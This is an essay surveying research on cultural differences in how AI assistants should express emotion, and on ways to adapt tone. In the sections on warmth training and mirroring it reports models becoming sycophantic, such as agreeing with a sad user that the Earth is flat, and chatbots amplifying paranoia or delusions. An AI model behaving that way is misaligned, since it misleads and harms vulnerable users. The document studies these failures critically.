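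On Japanese items with images, Gemma 3 27B did worse when the prompt was also in Japanese than when it was in English or Arabic. It chose the native speakers' answer 30.46% of the time with a Japanese prompt, 39.30% with an Arabic one and 44.14% with an English one. Dai and colleagues suggest that matching the languages may bring out stereotypes associated with Japan. They also think that models may rely on English for their reasoning, but this alone wouldn't explain why Arabic prompts did better than Japanese ones. Japanese users normally write everything in Japanese, the condition with the lowest of these scores.

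These accuracy figures don't mean that models misread most people's feelings. Guessing among the 14 options would be right about 7% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, keeping only situations in which leading models had predicted different emotions in different languages. This excluded everyday situations whose meaning is obvious everywhere. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are also old now, so newer models may do better.

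### Do models share one emotional vocabulary?

Models may have all these difficulties because they treat emotion words in every language as versions of English ones. Havaldar and colleagues tested this using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of words. They measured the distances between 271 emotions in each language and checked whether the pattern resembled the English one. When each language had its own separately trained model, the average correlation with English was 0.22 for Spanish, 0.21 for Chinese and 0.06 for Japanese. In XLM-RoBERTa, a single model trained on many languages, the correlations were 0.63, 0.44 and 0.49.

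The paper concludes that multilingual training pulls other languages' emotion words towards English. But separately trained models also differ in their data and training, which would lower the first set of correlations even if the words meant the same thing. Some of the similarity within the multilingual model could reflect meanings that speakers of these languages share. XLM-RoBERTa is also not a conversational assistant.

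*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) is more optimistic. It examines whether models represent emotion as people do and whether developers can control the emotional tone of models' output, with examples from Gemma 2 9B in English and Chinese. This is compatible with the failures described above, because a model could represent relief and excitement much as people do in both languages and still produce an excited reply for a user who would have preferred a calm one. If so, the model can already write the calm reply, and the remaining problem is deciding when it should.

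## What an appropriate register is and how to test for it

The argument's sixth premise is that a default register that doesn't adapt to its users is a fault worth correcting. This depends on some other register being more appropriate. But "appropriate" can mean at least four things, and a reply can be appropriate in one sense but not another.

### Four meanings of "appropriate"

| Meaning | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
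|---|---|---|
| Local match | Does the reply sound like what people here write? | Messages by local writers |
| Local approval | Do people here think an assistant should talk this way? | Judgements by local raters who know it is an assistant |
| Personal preference | Does this user like it? | The user's own choices |
| Benefit | Does it serve this user well? | What the user understands, decides and does afterwards |

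A company can't assume that people want an assistant to talk as they do. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, asked 498 speakers of African American English to answer hard questions about short videos, with suggestions from an assistant that used either their dialect or standard American English. They relied more on the standard version, and they also trusted and preferred it. Another group, 487 speakers of queer slang, also relied more on standard English but had no clear preference, and felt more as if someone was there when the assistant used slang. Some participants may have disliked a poor imitation, since language models have trouble writing African American English. Dialect also marks identity more strongly than emotional arousal does, so a calm reply to a Japanese user would probably not seem like mimicry.

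Local approval and personal preference can also differ. Suppose a nurse moves from Warsaw to Toronto. Her new neighbours may approve of an assistant that says "That's amazing!", while she finds it insincere. Or she may have come to enjoy Canadian enthusiasm and find Polish reserve cold, even when she writes in Polish. An assistant would misjudge her if it relied on her location in the first case or her language in the second. Someone who has always lived in Tokyo might be tired of formal service language and want to be teased, and other people's approval of that formality is no reason for an assistant to refuse.

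Such differences within a country may follow patterns. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that wishes varied with gender, education and cultural region, and that people with graduate or professional degrees were less likely to ask for politeness or friendship. One person's wishes also change with the occasion. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that the same person will expect different behaviour from a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant.

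Finally, people can like a reply that serves them badly. Suppose a grieving man has stopped speaking to his brother because his brother missed their mother's funeral. An assistant tells him that he is remarkably strong and has every right to be angry. He is comforted and gives the reply a thumbs-up, but he might have been better off with one that asked why his brother stayed away. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarizes randomized experiments, published in Science, in which validation from a model changed people's judgements of who was responsible for a conflict and their intentions to repair it. Users still preferred the validating replies.

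In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) suggest a more specific standard for benefit: a tone should not imply more than the system can deliver. They set up a warm assistant and a neutral one with GPT-5.2 and gave both the same requests. When a user in crisis asked for company, the warm assistant offered to stay with them in the conversation, which could suggest a continuing presence it couldn't provide. When a user asked about a rejected application, it said it was sorry. In a government chatbot, that would make the institution that rejected the application sound like the applicant's ally.

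Branch and Covaci wrote these situations to illustrate the problem and didn't test how users respond to them. Their standard also depends on local convention. "I'm here for you" may be a serious promise in one place and just a polite phrase in another, so even applying a rule against overpromising requires some knowledge of how local readers understand the words.

### Why a mismatch could be a fault

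Readers use tone as information, so an assistant whose tone doesn't fit their norms can mislead them, which is worse than mildly annoying them. If people in Poland take frequent smiling as a sign of insincerity, a Polish user may conclude that an assistant's praise means nothing and miss that a piece of work really is good. A user accustomed to lavish praise could instead take "This is solid work" as criticism.

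A mismatch can also make a service less effective. Sims and Tsai found that people followed a virtual doctor's advice more when the doctor's manner matched how they wanted to feel. This is some of the best evidence that register affects what people do as well as what they like, but it supports matching individuals' ideals rather than national averages.

The third concern is that assistants could change how people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment that tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in only one country. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: three about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the 118 participants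 to see short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

The researchers then used software to score how similar the Indian and American pieces on each topic were. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see which group's writing had shifted more, they compared assisted writing from each country with unassisted writing from the other. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards unassisted American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unassisted Indian writing (*d* = 0.12), though both effects were small.

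The leave emails are the most relevant to register, because they gave writers no reason to name a national dish or festival. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 82.9% of the emails written without AI but 60% of those written with it. Always guessing the more common country would have been right about 55% of the time, so the AI suggestions removed most of what the program could detect. In the festival pieces, Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI wrote more generically about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

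The experiment has several limitations:

- Pieces by writers from the same country also became more alike, so some of the convergence may have been towards GPT-4o's stock phrases rather than towards American culture.
- The statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.
- Everyone wrote in English, and the researchers didn't measure emotional tone.

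The paper also concludes that Americans benefited more from the suggestions, but the evidence is mixed. Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted but accepted more of them (25% against 19%). Their writing time fell by 35%, compared with 30% for Americans, though that difference could be due to chance.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote emails to a supervisor in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. Without AI, the Japanese emails contained more markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. The table shows how this count changed with each draft.

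| Writers | With the direct draft | With the apologetic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

People's emails therefore changed most when the draft's style was foreign to them, for both American and Japanese participants. This is partly due to the study's design, because on average 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so a draft further from someone's usual style was bound to produce a bigger change. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts that contrasted as much as possible. When they asked three current models for drafts in Japanese, all three wrote more indirectly than in English, so the drafts that Japanese employees ordinarily receive may disrupt their style less than the direct draft did.

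Both experiments show what people will accept from an AI while using it, but neither tested whether they wrote differently afterwards without it, as they would if it had a lasting effect on their norms. Sakai and colleagues suggest that recipients of such emails may gradually change their expectations, but they didn't study recipients.

Their results also suggest that some mismatches matter more than others. Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the apologetic one, while Americans kept about the same amount of both. The researchers think this may be because too little apology can offend a Japanese superior, while too much does an American little harm. If so, an assistant that knows little about the reader would be safer erring on the side of formality.

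### Why a mismatch might not matter

People often make allowances for a foreign manner. A Finnish customer who knows that an American company is effusive can ignore "We're thrilled to have you!" and get on with the task. Users may learn to skip an assistant's compliments in the same way. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. But someone new to an assistant, or in distress, may not know what to ignore. A user who ignores all praise also can't learn from praise that is deserved.

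People can also choose another assistant or use none. Of the 139 American participants who could have used both drafts in the email experiment, 36% left at least one unopened, and some who opened neither said writing for themselves felt more genuine. An assistant's manner might then be a matter of taste, like the design of a car. This argument is weaker where the available assistants all have a similar manner in the user's language, or where an employer or school chooses for everyone.

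The most serious objection is that matching a norm can help to preserve it. Leibo and colleagues describe conventions as behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and norms as behaviour that others encourage through approval and disapproval. They say norms are often arbitrary and help people live together, but can also keep bad behaviour going. Suppose people in one country expect women to apologize more than men when they ask for a pay rise. An assistant that followed local practice would write more apologetic requests for women than for men, and each one would add to the precedent.

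An assistant with a foreign manner sets precedents too, so refusing to adapt isn't neutral. It is more useful to ask whom a norm harms. Few people lose much if an assistant follows a local preference for fewer exclamation marks, but the norm about women's apologies disadvantages the people who follow it. This partly explains why a company could defer to Russian taste for dry humour while refusing to let Alisa condone domestic violence.

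Some norms of register will be hard to classify this way because people can't put them into words. Leibo and colleagues call a norm *implicit* when a community agrees on examples but can't state the rule, as with how close to stand to someone in conversation. The limit on enthusiasm is probably implicit too. So asking people to write down their country's rules may reveal less than showing them replies and asking for their reactions.

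### Does warmth make an assistant less accurate?

If warmth reduces accuracy, giving people the manner they approve of could serve them worse. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself.

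The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user stated a mistaken belief. For example, a warm model agreed with a sad user that the Earth is flat.

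To check whether any extra training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on versions of the replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth was probably responsible. The title of their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, states this more strongly.

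In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues replied in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the original study lacked an important control, because it had never trained models on the same conversations with their tone left unchanged. They collected a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table averages their results across the three models.

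| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models lost about as much accuracy when training didn't change the tone as when it did. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to training the models on long conversations but testing them on single questions.

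This is a strong objection to blaming warmth for the whole loss, but warmth may still explain part of it. If the conversations alone were responsible, the cold models in the first study should have deteriorated too, and mostly they didn't, though rewriting replies to be direct and concise may have offset the damage. Two of the three tests in the table were also multiple-choice, which gives a warm model less opportunity to soften or blur an answer. And on the reply's test of agreement with users, the original models already gave the agreeable answer at least 93% of the time, so warmth could hardly have raised that rate.

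Some of the reply's other results support the original claim. Instructing GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, which involves no training data, reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on examples closer to the tests. When every reply was warm, the models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points. When the tone suited the task, with warmth reserved for emotional support, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20.

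The two papers' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Adding warmth to every reply can make a model less reliable, and using it selectively reduces reliability less. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, so their training may have taught models to agree with people as well as to be kind. The calm reply about the exam is warm without endorsing any belief, and neither study shows that such warmth is harmful.

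Neither team varied arousal separately, so their results don't show whether an excited manner reduces accuracy more than a calm one. Both teams also used English-language tests. If Claude is warmer in Hindi than in English, it may also correct Hindi speakers less often, even if they approve of its tone. A company that offers different registers would need to test accuracy in each.

### A test that separates the four meanings

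Existing benchmarks mostly test whether models can predict or imitate a group's feelings. To find out whether a register is appropriate, researchers would need to show people replies that differ only in register and then see what happens. One such test could work like this:

1. **Fix the content.** Choose several topics, such as an exam result, a bereavement, a mistake at work, a medical question and a fault in some code. For each, list the facts and advice that every reply must include.
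2. **Have local people write the replies.** In each country, ask several writers to produce versions at three levels of arousal (calm, moderate and excited) and two levels of warmth. This gives six versions per topic from each writer.
3. **Check the versions.** Ask other local readers whether the replies really differ in arousal and warmth as intended, and whether they contain the same information.
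4. **Compare them blind.** Show raters in each country pairs of replies in random order, without telling them who wrote a reply or which register the writer intended.
5. **Ask separate questions.** Ask which reply sounds more like something a person there would write, which is more suitable for an assistant, and which the rater would rather receive.
6. **Measure what people do.** Give other participants one register each, then record whether they understood the reply, followed good advice and noticed errors.

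The second step avoids a problem with translation. A translated American reply might seem odd in Korean because of its phrasing, even if Koreans liked its level of enthusiasm. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) offers a model for collecting local writing on this scale. Wu and Piper translated summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and asked people in a country associated with each language to write the moral of each story. They collected three morals per story in each language, 588 in all.

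Wu and Piper found that two morals people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and two in the same language were only 0.011 more similar. A test with a single Mexican writer would therefore mostly measure that person's style rather than anything typical of Mexico. Human judges also preferred morals from leading models, although these varied less between languages than people's did, so people can approve of a reply that doesn't reflect how varied local writing is.

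They discarded about 12% of the human answers because these looked too much like AI output. Researchers testing registers would face the same difficulty, because if local writers secretly used ChatGPT, its default register would become part of the standard for judging it. But discarding everything that resembles AI writing would also exclude people who naturally write that way or have come to do so. Supervising the writers would be more expensive but more reliable.

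The fourth step could also test the argument's second premise, that people apply their own norms of expression to an AI. Researchers could tell half the raters that an assistant had written the replies and the other half that a person had, and explain the deception afterwards. If German raters wanted the same amount of enthusiasm in both cases, that would support the premise. If they tolerated more from a person, that would suggest they have separate norms for machines.

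The sixth step matters because the register people like can differ from the one that helps them. Some of the replies should contain a mistake, so researchers can see whether a pleasing register makes people less likely to notice it. Basoah and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted an assistant's suggestions, which is a better measure than asking whether they trusted it. But accepting more suggestions only helps if they are correct. For personal problems, researchers could ask a week later whether the participant had spoken to the estranged brother or gone back to the doctor. Such outcomes are harder to interpret, since avoiding a relative is sometimes the right decision.

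### Validating an arousal score in each language

A company with millions of conversations can't have people judge every reply, so it would want software to score arousal. The software could easily show cultural differences that don't exist or hide ones that do. The translated word list in the comparison of Twitter and Weibo posts had this weakness. Software could also mistake politeness for excitement. In the Japan–US email experiment, intensifiers such as "sincerely" and "truly" were among the main reasons the Japanese emails, which the researchers scored in English translation, counted as more indirect and polite. A program that took intensifiers as signs of excitement might score a formal Japanese apology as highly aroused.

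A plausible score can be wrong even in English. Shi and colleagues checked the automatic warmth measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had taken from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky. They had people rate replies for empathy on a five-point scale and used the ratings to identify the more empathetic reply in each pair. The measure's results matched theirs only 31% of the time, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, and human raters in the original study did find the warm models warmer. But a measure that performs this badly on a closely related judgement shouldn't be used in another language without checking.

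In the same research, people gave very different empathy ratings to the same text but tended to rank replies to the same question in the same order. Researchers could therefore check the score by asking native speakers of each language which of two replies to the same question sounds more excited, and counting how often the score ranks the replies the same way.

That would show whether the score ranks replies correctly within a language, but not whether the numbers mean the same thing in different languages. A program might give 0.6 to both an English reply and a Korean one, even though English readers find theirs moderately cheerful and Korean readers find theirs gushing. A company that aimed for 0.6 everywhere would then wrongly think its register was consistent. Bilingual readers could help link the scales by comparing replies across languages, although they may not perceive tone as monolingual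 speakers do.

### How much of the difference lies between countries

With results from several countries, researchers could calculate how much a user's country says about the register that user wants. They would divide the variation in preferred arousal into two parts. The variance *between countries* measures how far the countries' averages lie from one another, and the variance *between persons* measures how much people differ within a country. The share that country explains is:

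share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance between persons)

In a hypothetical case, the variance between countries is 0.05 and the variance between people within a country is 0.45. Country then explains 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%, of the variance in what people want, and the other 90% is between people in the same country.

The practical gain from setting the register by country would be smaller still. An assistant that used the worldwide average for everyone would typically miss a user's preference by √0.50, or 0.71 points on the arousal scale. Using each country's average would reduce the typical error to √0.45, or 0.67 points, a drop of only about 5%.

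*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) found that about 5% of the variation in support for military AI lay between the nine countries surveyed. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, cultural group explained between 5% and 33% of the variation, depending on the question. Even if country explained 33% of the variation in preferences about arousal, country-specific settings would reduce the typical error by only 18%.

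Some apparent differences between people are noise, which could change the calculation. As the PRISM ratings showed, one person can score the same greeting very differently on different occasions. If 0.25 of the 0.45 in the invented case came from such inconsistency, only 0.20 would represent lasting differences between people, and country would explain 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. To separate noise from lasting differences, researchers would have to ask each person to judge similar replies more than once. National habits in using rating scales could have the opposite effect, making countries look more different than they are.

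The share may also depend on the topic. People in different countries might want a similar tone for help with code but disagree about condolences. An average over all topics would hide this, so the researchers should report each topic separately.

Finally, the problem can be larger in a few countries than it is overall. Suppose one country's average preference is 0.45 points below the worldwide average, or two standard deviations on the scale of differences between countries. The worldwide setting would typically miss users' preferences there by 0.81 points, and a setting for that country would reduce this to 0.67, a 17% improvement. Those users would have a stronger complaint about the default than one would expect from the 10% figure, although most of the remaining error would still come from differences among them.

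## Ways to adapt the register to a place or a person

If tastes differ mostly among people in the same country, the obvious remedy is to let each user choose a register. Developers can also adapt the register by giving the model instructions, having it follow the user's own manner, training it, or altering its internal activity.

### Settings that users choose

On 19 December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Users can set each to More, Default or Less. According to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, some users were complaining about GPT-5.2's tone at the time. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that a choice applies to the current chat and all new ones, and works alongside any personality, custom instructions or saved memories.

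ChatGPT has separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so a user who wants the calm, warm reply to the exam news can in principle choose More warmth and Less enthusiasm. But OpenAI's examples suggest the two controls overlap. When asked for interview tips, ChatGPT begins "Interview preparation is generally improved by researching the company" with enthusiasm turned down, and "Preparation should include company research" with warmth turned down. Both are impersonal, and OpenAI describes the less enthusiastic style as "calmer and more objective", so someone who asks for less excitement may also get a less friendly reply.

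The settings also stay the same across topics, so a user who wants excitement about an exam but calm after a funeral would have to keep changing them. And they are relative to a default that OpenAI keeps adjusting. A user who chose Less enthusiasm in January 2026 may have found ChatGPT flatter in February, when the company made the default more measured.

It's unclear how many people use these controls. Users have to know the menu exists and work out whether the assistant's warmth, energy or praise is bothering them. A new user who finds ChatGPT insincere may just trust it less rather than change the settings. Anyone who leaves the settings alone gets the company's default, and the work of changing it falls most heavily on the people it doesn't suit.

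### Instructions for a place

Companies that build products on a model can choose a tone for all their users. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* advises them to define it in the system prompt. A tutoring company could write one system prompt for Brazil and another for Japan without retraining the model, and could undo the change in minutes.

In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says it wants its systems to use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". In ChatGPT, localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI is piloting a version for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods, but it doesn't mention changing the tone there. OpenAI listed no changes to localization in its August 2026 Model Spec update, so this policy probably still applies.

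Tone and substance are hard to separate, since a warmer reply can make the same business plan sound better. OpenAI promises to tell users when it removes or adds information for legal or local reasons, but it doesn't clearly extend that promise to changes in tone.

A company also has to decide what counts as evidence of where a user is. In OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user in the United States asks whether all lives matter, and the recommended reply explains the political history of the phrase. When someone asks the same question in Korean, the recommended reply is a simple yes. That is sensible for most people in Seoul, but a Korean speaker in Los Angeles might need the explanation.

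The best evidence that such instructions work comes from translation. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, studied five fictional emails from an American employee to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each one into Japanese with three different prompts:

- The basic prompt only asked for a translation.
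- The audience prompt told the model to act as an experienced business translator, said that the recipient was a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The detailed prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using the supervisor's surname and job title.

Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations from 1 to 7, without seeing the English. They judged whether the politeness, directness and formality were appropriate, and how willing they would be to do what the email asked.

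| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Audience | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Detailed | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts produced emails rated significantly more appropriate than the basic prompt's, but didn't differ significantly from each other. Only the detailed prompt significantly increased willingness to comply. Tenzer and colleagues also say that ratings became more consistent as the prompts gave more guidance, but their standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) don't show this.

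A Japanese-speaking assistant also coded the wording of the emails. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added an honorific suffix, which is a strange way to address a Japanese boss. The audience prompt replaced first names with surnames, and the detailed prompt added job titles. Directness hardly changed. The number of intensifiers rose from 6 in the English emails to 7 with the basic prompt and 12 with each of the other prompts, mostly because the translations contained stronger apologies and thanks. So adapting to Japan made some wording more intense, which a simple instruction to be reserved would have prevented.

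Tenzer and colleagues conclude that one line about the recipient's culture achieves most of the improvement, but their experiment can't show this because the audience prompt also assigned a role and asked for politeness. An instruction to be polite that didn't mention Japan might have worked just as well. The gains were modest, since even the basic translations scored well above the middle of the scale, and the study included no emails by Japanese writers for comparison. Raters also judged formality in a message from an employee rather than excitement in a message from an assistant.

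### National personas

Instead of describing the reader, as the audience prompt did, a national persona tells the model to *be* someone from the reader's country. This encourages the model to perform an identity. Told to answer as a Japanese person, it might add apologies, a proverb about perseverance and a reference to the user's family, though a friend in Japan might not include any of these.

Such caricature is likely because models' national personas vary less than real people do and sometimes reverse the differences between groups. Every user in a country also gets the same persona. Describing the reader and the situation, for example "a student who has just passed a professional exam", is less risky, although a description like "a Japanese supervisor" can still evoke stereotypes.

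In their position paper *AI as Relational Translator*, Xiao and Calvo (2026) suggest treating any cultural interpretation as a guess for the user to confirm. They discuss East Asian migrants in Western countries, whose habits may change the longer they live abroad. If one of them says "I'm fine", a system shouldn't assume either that all is well or that the person is hiding distress. It could ask gently and accept the answer. Xiao and Calvo recognize that some people are vague on purpose and don't want to be pressed. They haven't yet tested the idea with users.

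### Following the user's own manner

An assistant can also take its register from the conversation. This is called *mirroring*, and it requires no guess about nationality. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users can change the assistant's tone and style just by how they write, but only an explicit instruction can override its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity.

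The October 2025 Model Spec has an example close to the exam case. A user writes, with many repeated letters and exclamation marks, that they are going to be a lawyer. The recommended reply begins "Yessss congrats!" and asks which schools they are considering. The reply marked as a violation congratulates them and asks whether they feel ready for all the work. That reply is calmer but also dampens the user's joy, so the example doesn't show whether a calm reply that shared the joy would be acceptable. By the same principle, someone who writes "I passed the exam I had failed twice", with a full stop, should get a quieter response.

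OpenAI limits how far an assistant should adapt its register to a user. In one example, a user confesses romantic feelings and the assistant says it feels a special connection too. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation because it mirrors the user's emotion and suggests an exclusive bond. In another, a user dreads Monday and the assistant proposes an "epic breakfast" and "hype songs", which OpenAI rejects as hyperbolic.

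Mirroring suits people who want replies in the register they write in. Some people don't, and others can't write in the register they would prefer. A person using a second language may write plainly because they lack the vocabulary for anything livelier. An assistant can also misread what a person is expressing. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), 16 people tried a psychotherapy system whose avatars reflected their emotions. Some found this engaging, but others said the avatars exaggerated, or reacted when the participant had expressed no change of mood.

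The risks are greater when a user is distressed. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) introduces a four-point scale for how far a reply raises emotional intensity above the user's own:

| Score | Effect of the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the user's intensity or stays slightly below it | "That sounds frustrating." |
| 2 | Uses a stronger emotion word than the user did | "That must have been incredibly hurtful and unfair." |
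| 3 | Calls the event an outrage or catastrophe before the user does | "You should be furious that they treated you so poorly." |
| 4 | Sounds more upset than the user | "That's absolutely disgusting behavior." |

An assistant might be wise to stay slightly below the user's emotional intensity. Suppose a user begins at 2 on a 10-point scale and fully adopts the intensity of each reply. After ten replies, the user reaches 5.2 if each reply is 10% more intense than the message before it, and falls to 0.7 if each is 10% less intense. Real people don't follow a chatbot this closely, but even small exaggerations could add up over a long conversation.

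Simulations suggest that such loops can occur. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated more than 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other, though a model playing a paranoid person may be easier to influence than a real one. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites clinical work that lists emotional mirroring as one way a chatbot can amplify delusions. In interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), some people who had turned to a chatbot when distressed said they felt worse afterwards, and one thought that a chatbot that encourages overthinking is probably not very helpful.

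Matching elation can be dangerous too. Someone who hasn't slept for three days and is about to spend their savings on an invention may be having a manic episode, and "Yessss!" would be the wrong reply. In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance to cover signs of mania and delusion, telling the model to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false or harmful ideas. An assistant therefore has to judge whether a feeling fits the circumstances before matching it. This judgement also depends on culture, since ordinary celebration in one place could look like a loss of control in another.

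### Knowing when to acknowledge a feeling

An assistant has to decide whether to respond to a feeling before choosing how strongly to respond. In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in English and Japanese, focusing on *emotional validation*, which means telling people that their feelings make sense, as in "It makes sense that you feel frustrated."

Pang and colleagues assembled a collection of supportive conversations, about 120,000 utterances by their count. People labelled about 6% of the replies as validating or not, and a program trained on those labels labelled the rest. The team then gave models a conversation up to the user's latest message and had them predict whether the next reply should validate the user. They compared two small general-purpose models with MEGUMI, their own system, which combines the meaning of a message with the output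 of separate emotion detectors for English and Japanese.

They also asked three native speakers of each language to judge 200 utterances, half of which had been followed by a validating reply. The table shows how often each judge or system called for validation, calculated from the paper's precision and recall scores.

| | Full test set | 200 utterances judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as followed by validation | 36% | 50% |
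| Native speakers | not tested | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given no examples | 90% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, given three examples | 79% | 83% |
| MEGUMI | 47% | 41% |

The general-purpose models recommended validating almost everyone, even more readily in Japanese than in English. Llama recommended validation in 98% of the Japanese cases that called for it and 91% of the English ones, but only about 38% of its recommendations to validate were correct in either language, barely better than guessing. An assistant with this habit would sound sympathetic at first but later mechanical.

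However, the native speakers also wanted validation more often than the labels indicated. By their standard, MEGUMI validated too rarely, so scoring against the labels overstates how badly the general-purpose models did. People often disagreed about when to validate, which is another reason not to treat the labels as the correct answers.

The models were better at wording a validating reply than at choosing when to give one. Raters scored the original human replies 5.71 for how validating they felt, compared with 5.47 for GPT-4.1 nano and 5.33 for Llama. But an AI judge rated both models lower at acknowledging feelings in Japanese than in English. When given no examples, Llama scored 5.34 in English and 3.93 in Japanese, while GPT-4.1 nano scored 5.95 in English and 5.49 in Japanese.

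Much of this evidence can't show when Japanese people would validate one another, because Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to translate one of their main sources from English. The timing of validation in those conversations follows the habits of the original English speakers. The team also tested only small models, which may be much worse at this than today's leading assistants. Their design still suggests a practical improvement, which is to have one system decide whether acknowledging a feeling is appropriate and another write the reply. A company could train the first on judgements from each country without retraining the whole assistant.

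### Training on more than one set of preferences

All the methods so far work around the register the assistant learned in training. Developers could instead stop averaging people's preferences. For example, they could give the reward model information about the user's group, so that it learns r(x, y, g) instead of r(x, y), where x is the message, y is the reply and g is the group. The same reply to the same message can then earn a high reward for one group and a low one for another.

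In the earlier worked case, where group A favoured the excited reply and the smaller group B the calm one, giving each group its favourite raised the share of matched choices from 65% to 77%. But that assumed the assistant always knew the user's group. If it puts a share *e* of each group in the wrong one, the result becomes:

match = 0.77 − 0.54*e*

If the assistant misclassified more than about 22% of users (*e*), it would do worse than one that was excited with everybody, unless it used the register most users prefer whenever it was unsure. Guessing from country and language could easily produce that many errors in a city with a large immigrant population.

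Developers could also avoid fixed groups by training a reward model to find several patterns of preference in the data and then estimate which one fits a new user. For example, a user might start with a 30% chance of belonging to group B. If the user chooses a calm reply over an excited one, that chance rises to 60%, because members of B make that choice far more often. At that point, the user is equally likely to prefer either reply next time. After a second calm choice, the chance that the user belongs to B rises to 84%, and the chance that the user will choose the calm reply again is 62%.

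Learning a user's preferences from their choices between replies adapts the register to individuals without asking where they come from. But ordinary users rarely compare two replies, and people's ratings of similar greetings can be very inconsistent, so an assistant might need many more than two choices. It would also have to store a profile of the user's emotional tastes, which some people would find intrusive.

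If developers want a single assistant that doesn't neglect the minority, they could train it to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worse. In the worked case, the assistant would then give each reply half the time. This is fairer to group B, whose match rises from 30% to 50%, but group A's match falls further, from 80% to 50%. The unpredictable register would probably also annoy both groups.

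All these methods need candidate replies that vary in register. Negatively correlated sampling is one way to produce them. No published experiment appears to have applied group-conditional training to emotional arousal and tested the result with users in several countries.

### Steering a model's internal activity

*Steering* changes the model's activity while it writes, without changing what it has learned. Developers first find a direction in this activity that corresponds to an emotion, such as the emotion vectors that Anthropic's researchers extracted from Claude. They then add some of it at each step:

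h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point, v is the direction for a trait such as enthusiasm, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the text towards enthusiasm and a negative one away from it. α can take any value, unlike a three-position menu, so a company could in theory make small adjustments for each user.

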